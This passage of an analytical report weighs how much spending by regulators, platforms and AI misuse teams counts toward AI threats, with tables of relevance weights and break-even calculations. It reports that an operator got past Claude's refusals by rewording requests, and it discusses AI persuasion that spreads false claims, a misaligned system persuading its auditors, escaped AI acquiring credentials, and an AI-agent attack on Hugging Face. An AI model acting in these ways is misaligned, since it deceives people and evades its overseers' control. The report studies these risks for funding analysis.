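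It is unclear whether FTC scrutiny would raise or lower AI risk. The FTC can demand documents and testimony that outside researchers never see. It is also expected to examine METR, the nonprofit that tests leading models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. That scrutiny might make evaluators more careful, or reluctant to write down what they find.

### Two weights for one budget

A single relevance weight can't describe competition enforcement, so the table gives one set of guesses for each threat. The guesses use the same three factors as before (share, carry-over and direction) and the $340 million that the two US agencies spend on civil competition work.

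| Threat | Guess | Share | Carry-over | Direction | Weight | Money counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Low | 3% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.09% | $0.3 million |
| Concentration of power | Central | 8% | 20% | 0.7 | 1.1% | $3.8 million |
| Concentration of power | High | 16% | 40% | 1 | 6.4% | $22 million |
| Loss of control | Harmful | 16% | 10% | −1 | −1.6% | −$5.4 million |
| Loss of control | Central | 8% | 5% | −0.2 | −0.08% | −$0.3 million |
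| Loss of control | Helpful | 16% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.4% | $1.4 million |

The shares come from the narrow and broad counts of cases, with a guess between them. Carry-over is low for concentration of power because most of the cases concern distribution, and lower still for loss of control because few closely relate to decisions about how fast to train a model. The direction figures are little more than opinions.

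Adding the two central sums to get $3.5 million would be a mistake, since a dollar of protection against one threat need not be worth a dollar of protection against the other. If v₁ is the good done by the next direct dollar against concentration of power, and v₂ the same for loss of control, an extra dollar of enforcement is worth

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂

With the central weights, enforcement does net harm only if v₂ is more than 14 times v₁, but with the harmful guess for loss of control, the threshold falls to about 70% of v₁. Two people who agree on every fact about the budget can therefore disagree about whether it should grow, so a count of spending should report both weights and let readers supply the values.

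The weights cover the cases the agencies bring and leave out most of the legal obstacle to a joint pause. The Sherman Act would still apply if the agencies' budgets were halved, and private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages. A business review letter approving a specific safety protocol would cost almost nothing, and could do more than any budget increase to change whether enforcement raises or lowers the risk of loss of control.

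## Trust-and-safety teams: what commercial interest and legal duty pay for

The budgets examined so far belong to governments, but most of the protection against online manipulation and fraud comes from companies, whose trust-and-safety teams try to keep abuse off their own services. They start with written rules about what people may post. Software scans uploads, removes what clearly breaks the rules and sends some doubtful cases to human moderators. The teams also look for networks of fake accounts, hear appeals, and report crimes such as child abuse to the authorities.

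AI adds much more difficulty to some of these jobs than to others. A fraudster who advertises with a cloned voice still needs an account, and a team can close it without knowing that the voice is fake. Synthetic sexual imagery is harder to handle because platforms find many child abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list. Covert influence campaigns, in which one operator poses as many independent people, no longer need many writers. An AI system that persuades people in individual conversations may not break any rules.

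### What the companies say they spend

Most public figures come from the companies themselves, often in response to critics. In September 2021, after the Wall Street Journal published stories based on leaked documents, Meta's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that the company had invested over $13 billion in the area since 2016. Arise TV's *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016* adds that the 40,000 include outside contractors who moderate content. In November, Meta's *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business* (2021) put that year's spending at more than $5 billion.

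Meta's later totals are hard to reconcile with its 2021 rate of spending. As of April 2024, Meta's *Preventing election interference* gave a total of more than $20 billion since 2016, although spending at the 2021 rate would have brought it to about $25 billion. Six months later, a Meta official told Canadian members of parliament that the company had invested more than $50 billion, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca (2024). Meta could not plausibly have spent another $30 billion on moderation in six months, so the official either misspoke or was using a much wider definition.

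TikTok's chief executive promised under oath to spend over $2 billion on trust and safety, according to Ascott (2025) in *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*. Leesa-nguansuk (2025), in *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures*, quotes the company as saying it spends $2 billion a year.

| Who gives the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, November 2021 | over $5 billion in 2021 | safety and security |
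| Meta, by April 2024 | over $20 billion since 2016 | safety and security teams and technology |
| Meta official, October 2024 | over $50 billion since 2016 | safety and security |
| TikTok, July 2025 | $2 billion a year | trust and safety worldwide |
| Ofcom, year to March 2026 | £72.6 million | online safety regulation in Britain |

"Safety and security" can include a lot of work that has little to do with fraud or manipulation, such as removing violent videos. None of the companies breaks down its figures in enough detail for outsiders to separate the different kinds of work.

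Regulators spend far less. *The Office of Communications Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) shows that the online safety budget of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, rose from £41.6 million in 2022/23 to £72.6 million in 2025/26. That year, Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services and issued 18 fines. But the law it enforces covers 130 priority offences and more than 100,000 services, according to SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* (2026), so the 2025/26 budget comes to about £700 per service.

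### Fewer moderators and more software

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders somewhat better data on staff. According to the European Commission, the Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation teams, including the teams' language skills.

TikTok's reports show a steep fall in its number of EU moderators. It had 6,287 in late 2023 and 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*), then 5,807 in December 2024 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, about 41% fewer than two years earlier but 64 more than six months earlier (Shopifreaks, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). That is about one moderator for every 50,000 users.

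The worldwide staff numbers are less informative. In a filing required by California, TikTok reported more than 40,000 trust-and-safety professionals at the end of 2023, but in the equivalent filing for late 2025 it reported only "thousands". Meta still gives about 40,000 in a report on disinfocode.eu, the same number as in 2021. Since Meta's figure has not changed through years of reorganisation, it was probably never a careful count.

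The cuts have continued in 2026. More than 400 trust-and-safety staff left TikTok's London offices in 2025, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. The company made a second round of cuts in July 2026 and described them to Lo (2026), in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, as a reorganisation to keep its teams "scalable and agile". Outlook Business' *TikTok Cuts 250 Jobs, Closes Nashville Office Amid Global Restructuring* (2026) reports 250 redundancies in Nashville and 667 roles at risk in Dublin, where TikTok also promised hundreds of new specialist safety jobs.

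Meta has gone further towards automation. In June 2026 AI did half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Employees told the Guardian in November that some groups had lost half or two-thirds of their people and were working as "skeleton teams", as quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*.

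Having fewer human moderators does not necessarily mean less protection for users. Software made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 without human review, according to Social Media Today, and people reviewed the remaining six million or so. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight large platforms, likewise found that software made the vast majority of them. A Meta spokesperson said that the company's newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026).

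Meta ran those tests itself, and an average over all violations is a poor guide to performance on the difficult ones. Its employees said the tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English. TikTok moderators quoted by Capital said the software mistook hand gestures for guns and wall stains for blood, and missed emoji combinations users had chosen to evade it. None of this evidence measures how well the systems detect synthetic images or voices, which matters most for estimating carry-over.

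Companies also have few human moderators for some of the languages that their software handles poorly. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, compared the reports of four large companies and found very limited capacity for smaller European languages. In 2024 TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Fraudsters who can now write fluently in any language have more reason to target those with few or no moderators.

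### What advertisers and the law will pay for

Meta says it spends this money because users don't want to see harmful content and advertisers don't want to appear beside it. This incentive is real, but it works best for content that people find unpleasant. It is much weaker for scams, which have to look attractive to succeed. Victims may not complain until weeks later, and the fraudster may be a paying advertiser. A covert political campaign can even increase the time people spend on a site.

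A platform could spend less on safety than the social harm warrants, even if it can easily afford more. In *My First Guest Post*, an essay on why big platforms under-invest in safety, Bellack argues that money at companies like Meta and Google is "effectively infinite". Every team can explain why it needs more staff, so safety has to compete with projects that promise growth. If Bellack is right, cost is not what limits moderation, so cheaper tools would not necessarily lead a platform to do more of it.

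Legal duties can fill some of the gap. The best evidence is Meta's fact-checking programme, which the company effectively ended in the United States but still described in its risk report to EU regulators, though with less emphasis than a year earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. Meta had the same advertisers in both places, but fact-checking was voluntary in the United States and watched by a regulator in the EU. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* found that Google and YouTube had also narrowed their references to misinformation. The law therefore seems to slow companies' retreat from this work without preventing it.

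The Digital Services Act didn't protect the moderators' jobs either. TikTok cut its EU staff while the act was in force, and the European Commission has brought four sets of allegations against it in two years, the latest in July 2026 over child safety (Foo, 2026, *Preliminary findings under Digital Services Act find TikTok in breach*). The act requires companies to reduce harm, and a company may argue that software does this better than people. To dispute this, a regulator needs its own evidence about the software.

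Ofcom's funding for online safety regulation should be fairly durable while the law lasts. New fees will recover the cost from companies with at least £250 million of qualifying worldwide revenue, at a planned rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. A company with £1 billion of such revenue would pay £200,000 to £300,000 a year. A fee that small would hardly be worth lobbying against, although companies may well lobby against the duties.

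### Misuse teams inside AI companies

AI companies also employ people to find customers who use their models to do harm. This work addresses AI threats more directly than ordinary moderation does, because the team can see a campaign while its operator is still preparing it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes an extortion operation that used the company's coding tool, a fraudulent North Korean employment scheme, and a criminal with basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. The 2026 report of the same title covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas of harm, including fraud, influence operations, surveillance, and cyber and biological misuse. It also covers distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Stopping distillation protects the company's business as well as the public, so this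 spending serves a commercial interest too.

The influence cases show that a campaign now needs few people. One person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to produce at least 1,500 invented headlines for videos aimed at rural voters. In another case, a platform linked to a Turkish company ran about a thousand fake accounts on X to influence politics in Malaysia. Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some of that operator's requests, but the operator reworded them and continued.

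Anthropic banned the accounts behind these campaigns and passed identifying details to other companies. But most of the campaigns it describes had limited reach. It found no evidence that the Malaysian network had spread to genuine communities, and the one exact match it found for a Russian state-media operator's post on Telegram had about 2,000 views. Campaigns it missed may have reached more people.

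The cases also suggest that ordinary trust-and-safety work will carry over to AI-written text. Anthropic noticed a network of about 70 invented news sites partly because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Many of the network's roughly 250 commenting accounts were created in the same two months. A platform can use such clues whether a person or a model wrote the text. Tech Policy Press similarly notes that Meta's work on coordinated fake accounts relies largely on signals unrelated to content. This advantage may shrink, since the Malaysian platform made its accounts behave like ordinary users for a while before using them.

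AI companies generally don't publish the size of their misuse teams, so there is little evidence on what the teams cost. Ban counts are available for some kinds of misuse, but they don't measure spending, because a ban could take a minute of computing or a month of someone's time. In the year to March 2026, for example, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules, using automated safeguards and investigators.

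Definitions differ on whether this work counts as AI safety. Anthropic describes its measures against misuse as "safety and security" and warns that the risks will grow as models become more capable. Existing estimates of AI safety spending mostly leave this work out. The 2026 funder bulletin includes no companies' internal spending, and the overview begun in 2023 excludes disinformation. A donor who relied on either would overlook a team that bans fraudsters from an AI model.

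### An AI system that argues better than experts

Fake accounts and scams existed before AI, but a more distinctive danger is that AI systems may be better than people at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Britain's AI Security Institute supported the work.

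In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for cash bonuses of up to £1,000, or £10 if they had been chosen at random.

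| Human persuaders | Shift achieved by the humans | Additional shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. That reduced AI's lead from 6.0 to 4.1 points when each round is compared with the AI results from the same experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

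The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Speed explains much of AI's advantage over the debaters. AI normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write at the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones.

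Trust-and-safety teams rely on users to report abuse. Participants in the donation experiment found AI more enjoyable and empathetic than the canvassers. People who enjoyed a conversation and didn't notice its errors have no reason to report it, and a platform whose users are content has little commercial reason to intervene. Hackenburg and colleagues add that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

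The experiment suggests that a platform could remove AI's advantage in a single conversation by limiting the length and speed of messages. But an AI system under these limits would still match a coached champion and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

The effects also faded. In a September 2026 follow-up, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid for their attention, a median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments, and few people would give a stranger's political message that much time.

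Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that platforms' identity checks still limit whom an AI system can contact. If so, removing fake accounts would still help against a much more persuasive AI. It does not help when the persuasion comes through an AI company's own chatbot, where the account is genuine and the user started the conversation. In that case, the company decides which positions its model will argue for, and the trust-and-safety staff work for that company.

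### Whether any of this helps against loss of control

Trust-and-safety teams look for people who abuse a service, but their work could also help against an AI system that acts on its own, most plausibly by limiting its access to accounts. A system that had escaped its developer would probably need email, payment services and rented computers, and identity checks or tools that detect automated behaviour could make these harder to get.

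Anthropic's cases suggest that this obstacle is easy to get around. An attacker used one stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations while appearing to be a legitimate customer. An AI system that can steal credentials could do the same. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did so without opening accounts on a social network, so checks on those accounts would often miss such attacks.

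Persuasion also connects the two threats. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. Those conversations would take place inside the developer, where a platform's moderators have no role. The developer's misuse team might be able to adapt its monitoring to detect this, but its usual remedy, closing an account, doesn't work on the company's own system.

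### What weight the money deserves

Meta's $5 billion and TikTok's $2 billion, both public figures, give a base of about $7 billion a year. This is a poor estimate of industry spending because it mixes a 2021 figure with a 2025 one and omits Google, X and many others. Ofcom's budget would add only about $100 million. The table applies three sets of guesses to the $7 billion, for manipulation and fraud only.

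| Guess | Share (s) | Carry-over (c) | Direction (d) | Weight | Money counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.6% | $42 million |
| Central | 25% | 25% | 0.8 | 5% | $350 million |
| High | 40% | 50% | 1 | 20% | $1.4 billion |

The share is the weakest of the three guesses, because "safety and security" covers so much and nobody publishes a breakdown. Carry-over should be high for finding fake accounts, lower for recognising synthetic images, and close to zero for persuasion that breaks no rule. The direction factor accounts for legitimate posts being removed. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, some of which may have been mistakes.

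A weight between 1.5% and 15% seems defensible, so the $7 billion counts as roughly $100 million to $1 billion. The weight should be near the low end for influence campaigns, which advertisers hardly notice, and near the high end for fraud that depends on fake accounts. Misuse teams at AI companies should get a weight close to 100% for their work on fraud and influence, but their spending can't be added to the estimate because no budget has been published.

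A weight of 0% to 0.5% is more reasonable for loss of control. If 5% of the money goes to identity checks and detecting automated accounts, and 2% of that carries over to loss of control, the weight is 0.1% and the $7 billion counts as $7 million of spending on that risk. Platform moderation does almost nothing against biological weapons or attacks on software, though misuse teams in AI companies work on both.

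Even the direction of the effect on concentration of power is uncertain. The operator in Malaysia received a request for a million artificial views on the sitting prime minister's account. A team that removes such a network makes it harder for a government to fake popular support, but it also gives a few companies control over which political accounts people can see. A weight between −1% and 1% would allow for either effect being larger.

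## How the ranking of underfunded threats changes

Each of the four kinds of outside spending now has a range of relevance weights, so one table can compare the five threats. The column for spending labelled "AI safety" is the least certain, because no published count splits that spending by threat. The table assigns loss of control $300 million of the roughly $550 million in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025, since some of that total pays for other things.

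A headcount gives a similar figure. 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. If each costs $300,000 a year, as AI Impacts assumed in 2017, the total is $300 million a year. The match is partly coincidental, since the headcount probably includes staff at AI companies, whose pay the bulletin leaves out.

80,000 Hours estimates that tens of people work on each of many other risks, which at the same cost per person means $3 million to $30 million per risk. The table's other labelled figures fall in that range. The $10 million for biology is the upper end of a 2024 guess for work on AI and biology. The $4 million for concentration of power comes from the only public grant round on the subject known in September 2025, though more money was available privately. The figures for cyber misuse and for manipulation and fraud are guesses.

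| Threat | Labelled money | Outside budget | Low weight | High weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | $300M (judgement) | $22B cyber defence (sourced, US only) and $7B trust and safety (sourced, two companies worldwide) | 0% for both | 1% and 0.5% | $300M to $555M |
| Cyber misuse | $20M (judgement) | $22B (sourced, US only) | 1% | 10% | $240M to $2.2B |
| Biological misuse | $10M (sourced, but a guess) | $11.3B (sourced, US only) | 0.5% | 5% | $67M to $575M |
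| Concentration of power | $4M (sourced, one grant round) | $340M (sourced, US only) | 0.09% | 6.4% | $4M to $26M |
| Manipulation and fraud | $10M (judgement) | $7B (sourced, two companies worldwide) | 1.5% | 15% | $115M to $1.1B |

All the weights are judgements. The "sourced" budgets come from published figures, some of which were added or divided. The 1% weight for cyber defence against loss of control is new and equals the bottom of the range for cyber misuse. Competition enforcement would change the loss-of-control total by about $5 million at most, so the table leaves it out.

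### The order under each counting rule

In the next table, rank 1 is the threat with the least money.

| Threat | Labelled money only | All weights low | All weights high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 1 ($4M) | 1 ($4M) | 1 ($26M) |
| Biological misuse | 2, tied ($10M) | 2 ($67M) | 3 ($575M) |
| Manipulation and fraud | 2, tied ($10M) | 3 ($115M) | 4 ($1.1B) |
| Cyber misuse | 4 ($20M) | 4 ($240M) | 5 ($2.2B) |
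| Loss of control | 5 ($300M) | 5 ($300M) | 2 ($555M) |

The low weights barely change the order, but they shrink the gaps. Loss of control gets 15 times as much funding as cyber misuse when spending is counted by label, but only 1.25 times as much with low weights. With high weights, loss of control falls from the best-funded threat to the second-worst funded, almost level with biology.

The weights can vary independently. Someone could reasonably think that ordinary cyber defence helps a lot against AI-enabled attacks while most biosecurity spending helps very little. Any two of loss of control, cyber misuse, biology and manipulation can swap places in the ranking under some combination of weights within the ranges.

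Concentration of power has less money than loss of control, cyber misuse or manipulation at every weight in the table. This remains true if platform moderation is included at a weight of −1% to 1%, which subtracts or adds up to $70 million. Concentration of power would then have at most $96 million. That is more than the lowest total for biology, so the claim that it is the least funded threat of all is slightly weaker than the claim that it has less than those three.

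### The break-even weight

A donor comparing two threats doesn't need an exact relevance weight. It is enough to know whether the weight is above or below the point at which threat B stops looking less funded than threat A. That break-even weight is

w* = (A's total − B's labelled money) / B's outside budget

Suppose threat A receives $300 million, while threat B has $100 million labelled as AI safety and an outside budget of $11 billion. The break-even weight, above which B has more money than A, is $200 million divided by $11 billion, or about 1.8% of the outside budget. Someone who is sure that the weight is at least 5% can conclude that B is better funded without estimating the weight more precisely.

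The next table applies the formula to the figures above, with loss of control as threat A. The $300 million column uses the judgement in the first table. The $550 million column assumes that all the money in the bulletin went to loss of control. That assumption is too generous, but $550 million is also close to the total for loss of control when its outside money is counted at the high weights.

| Threat B | Break-even if loss of control has $300M | Break-even if it has $550M | Central guess | Range in the first table |
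|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 1.3% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 1% to 10% |
| Biological misuse | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Manipulation and fraud | 4.1% | 7.7% | 5% | 1.5% to 15% |
| Concentration of power | 87% | 161% | 1.1% | 0.09% to 6.4% |

Cyber misuse is probably better funded than loss of control, since the central guess for its weight is above both break-even weights. Biology is probably worse funded, though not by much if loss of control has only $300 million. Whether manipulation and fraud are better funded depends on which total for loss of control is right. Concentration of power would need a weight of 87% to match loss of control, which is not defensible for a budget spent mostly on cases that don't involve AI.

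The guesses about labelled money for threat B hardly affect these results. If cyber misuse had $60 million instead of $20 million, its break-even weight would fall from 1.3% to 1.1%. The size of the outside budget matters much more, and three of the four budgets cover only the United States. If the United States pays for about a quarter of the world's government biosecurity spending, the world's outside budget for biology is about $45 billion, and the break-even weight falls from 2.6% to about 0.6%. Foreign money may have a lower weight than American money, but its weight would have to be far lower to cancel a fourfold increase.

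The loss-of-control total is also too low because it omits AI companies and government institutes. A higher total raises every break-even weight. These two omissions have opposite effects, and there is too little data to tell which is larger.

### Money compared with the size of the threat

A threat that receives little money may not need more, because the threat itself may be small. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the group's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk they knew about, they estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

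| Risk in the survey | If nobody takes further measures | With cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

These probabilities are too close to rank. The 95% intervals are 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for power centralization, and both include the estimate for misalignment. The categories also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added up or treated as shares of a total. The survey's "false information" category covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, which makes it a poor match for manipulation and fraud.

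The experts' absolute estimates are probably too high. Experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though with a far stricter definition. The ranking depends only on the ratios between threats, so inflating every estimate by the same factor would not change it. But the experts rated only risks in their own fields, with 34 to 163 people per risk, and those in some fields may overestimate more than those in others.

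To include size, a donor can multiply A's total in the break-even formula by the ratio of B's probability to A's. The survey puts cyber and biological misuse in one category, and those two rows together have $30 million of labelled money and $33.3 billion of outside money. The adjustment raises the break-even weight against loss of control from 0.8% to 1.0%, because a bigger threat deserves more money. The lowest weights in the first table average 0.83% across the two budgets, so the adjustment changes the answer only at the bottom of the range. The adjustment assumes that the threats are equally solvable, which the survey didn't cover.

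The survey counts a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, so a donor who cares mainly about human extinction would give loss of control a much larger share than 17 against 21. If loss of control is ten times as serious as each of the other threats, its $300 million is equivalent to $30 million for any one of them. Cyber misuse, biology and manipulation all have more than that even at their low weights, so loss of control becomes more underfunded than any of the three. Concentration of power has between $4 million and $26 million, so it remains more underfunded than loss of control.

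That result depends on how one defines concentration of power. The survey's definition includes the unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, while the $4 million grant round was for AI-enabled concentration of power in a much narrower sense. The $340 million doesn't include courts, trade unions or tax authorities, all of which do something about inequality. Pairing the probability of the broad threat with the money for the narrow one makes the broad threat look more neglected than it is. The weight is uncertain for a similar reason. In *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, the person who wrote 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem says the relative importance of deliberate power grabs and gradual economic change still isn't well understood. Competition enforcement would presumably help more against gradual change.

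### An estimate that half the risk lies elsewhere

The 2023 forum post *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates an 11.7% probability of existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all economically valuable mental work as well as a professional) arrives by 2070. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 percentage points of that estimate and everything else for 6.0. The post was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

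The calculation starts from two forecasts on the website Metaculus: a 38% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that AI would cause such a disaster. Multiplying them gives about 17%. Dividing that by a 65% chance that general AI arrives by 2070 gives 26%.

The writers then built a tree of scenarios that branches on how intensely AI developers and countries compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several become dominant, and whether the systems do what their operators want. For each of the 16 endpoints, they guessed how often humans would lose control and whether civilisation could recover. Across the tree, loss of control caused 35% of the catastrophes, but about 63% of those were permanent, compared with about 35% of the others. Loss of control therefore accounts for about half of the existential risk.

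The even split therefore comes from many guesses, all point estimates. The writers acknowledge that they had little time to test them and couldn't analyse the uncertainty. They also give a separate figure only for loss of control, and not for the other causes, which include nuclear war, pandemics, permanent dictatorship and a disappointing future in which humanity locks in poor values, so the 6.0% can't be used to fill the rows of the first table.

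The writers inferred that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to causes other than loss of control, especially engineered pandemics and nuclear war made more likely by AI. They suggested, for example, persuading nuclear powers to stop planning to launch on warning of an attack, and regulating the use of AI in research that could also serve weapons makers. Since the foundation already funded AI and biosecurity, they thought it was well placed for work that combined the two.

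A commenter named David replied that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants already covered AI quite a bit. One of the writers had searched the grant database and found nothing. David said the work was part of the general biosecurity grants, since early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production also help against an AI-designed disease. He also pointed out that the post ignored cyber attacks, which the writer conceded. The writer had counted grants by label, while David was in effect giving ordinary biosecurity a high relevance weight.

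The figures in the first table can test the recommendation. Counted by label, loss of control has $300 million and the other four threats have $44 million together, so if the risk were split evenly between loss of control and the other four, moving a lot of money to them would be justified. With the low weights, the other four have about $426 million, and the split no longer justifies moving money to them. But the weights cover any serious AI-driven harm, while the post is about catastrophes from which humanity never recovers. A hospital programme that helps in a bad outbreak may do little in one that kills most people. If the outside budgets are less than about 70% as useful against permanent catastrophes as the low weights assume, the figures support the recommendation again.

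### Published claims that an area is neglected

The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to write a landscape report on AI safety. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, argues that turning research into law is neglected, and cites quick estimates that funding for this work is less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate the volumes. His main evidence is Jason Green-Lowe's count of LinkedIn profiles, which found about three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Assuming equal costs per person, that ratio fits the 10% figure only if technical research employs at least 2.3 times as many people as governance research, which is plausible.

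Election spending has since complicated the claim. In the months before the November 2026 congressional elections, AI money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count of official filings up to October 20. By then, groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent $39 million on candidates, and Leading the Future, a network backed by AI investors and OpenAI's president that favours lighter, more uniform rules, had spent about $34 million.

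The $39 million is about 7% of the labelled total for 2025 and about 2% of the forecast for 2026. Adding it to ordinary advocacy would probably leave the 10% claim roughly intact. But safety advocates no longer lack money in every kind of politics, since they outspent their opponents on candidates. In the race where both sides spent most conspicuously, a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety rules, and a Leading the Future affiliate spent $8.3 million on the other side. Bores lost his primary by 35% to 39%.

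A gross total would be misleading because it would include opponents' money. Dickens considers AI companies' policy spending mostly counterproductive, because they mostly lobby against safety rules. If that money had a weight of −1 and the safety groups' money a weight of 1, the $73 million would net to $5 million. The real balance may be worse. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and it has a nonprofit arm that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. HR NEWS reports from the same analysis that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped.

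Dickens, though, was asking specifically for people to brief policymakers about extinction risk and to draft bills that legislators can sponsor. He lists seven organisations that do the briefing, some with at most one full-time person working on it, and three that write bills, one of them mostly defunct. Campaign spending doesn't replace either activity, so this narrower version of the claim still stands.

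Dickens also describes a group of problems, including the misuse of AI to cause existential harm, as more neglected than misalignment. This claim holds up less well. It is right if only spending labelled "AI safety" is counted, but when outside budgets are included, cyber misuse has more money than loss of control at most weights in its range, and biology could have more or less. Dickens didn't recommend working on these problems, though. He argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, it will either help solve them, in which case early work adds little, or arrive before anyone has solved them. Slowing AI down seemed more useful to him. He was unsure about this, but his argument is about solvability, so counting spending can't settle it.

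80,000 Hours contrasts about 1,000 people working on alignment and control with tens working on many other risks. That contrast still holds for concentration of power in the narrow sense. It is a poor guide to cyber misuse, since about as many people left CISA in early 2025 as work on alignment and control.

### When the budgets move

The rapid growth of labelled money can change the ranking by itself. The bulletin forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026. If loss of control keeps the same share, it will receive about $980 million. Even if the other threats' labelled money grows at the same rate, biology's break-even weight will rise from 2.6% to about 8%, which is above every weight in the first table. Biology would then be less funded than loss of control at all of those weights, whereas a year earlier the ranking depended on the weight.

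The forecast includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, most of which probably won't go to loss of control. Removing the $250 million from the forecast total and assigning a third of it to biology still leaves the break-even weight above 6%.

A relatively small cut to an outside budget can outweigh all labelled spending on a threat. The $386 million cut in CISA's request for 2027 is under 2% of the $22 billion. At a weight of 10%, which is reasonable for CISA, it would remove about $39 million of protection against AI-enabled attacks, nearly twice the guess in the table for all labelled spending on cyber misuse. The military's cyber budget would grow by $5.4 billion in the same year. If defence kept its present share of that budget, total US spending on cyber defence would rise by about $3 billion, and an analyst who applied one fixed weight to the total would record an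 improvement even though the part that protects the public shrank.

A large incident could move money the other way. The White House's separate request for $88.2 billion over five years shows how large a response to a pandemic can be. If Congress had granted it in full and spread it evenly over those years, the yearly outside budget for biology would have been about 2.6 times as large, and the break-even weight would have dropped from 2.6% to 1.0%.

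After an incident, new spending may go to a different threat from the one that caused it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was a failure of control, but the agents did their damage by hacking, so a government might well respond by spending more on cyber defence. An extra $5 billion of such spending would count as $50 million to $500 million against cyber misuse, and at most $50 million against loss of control.

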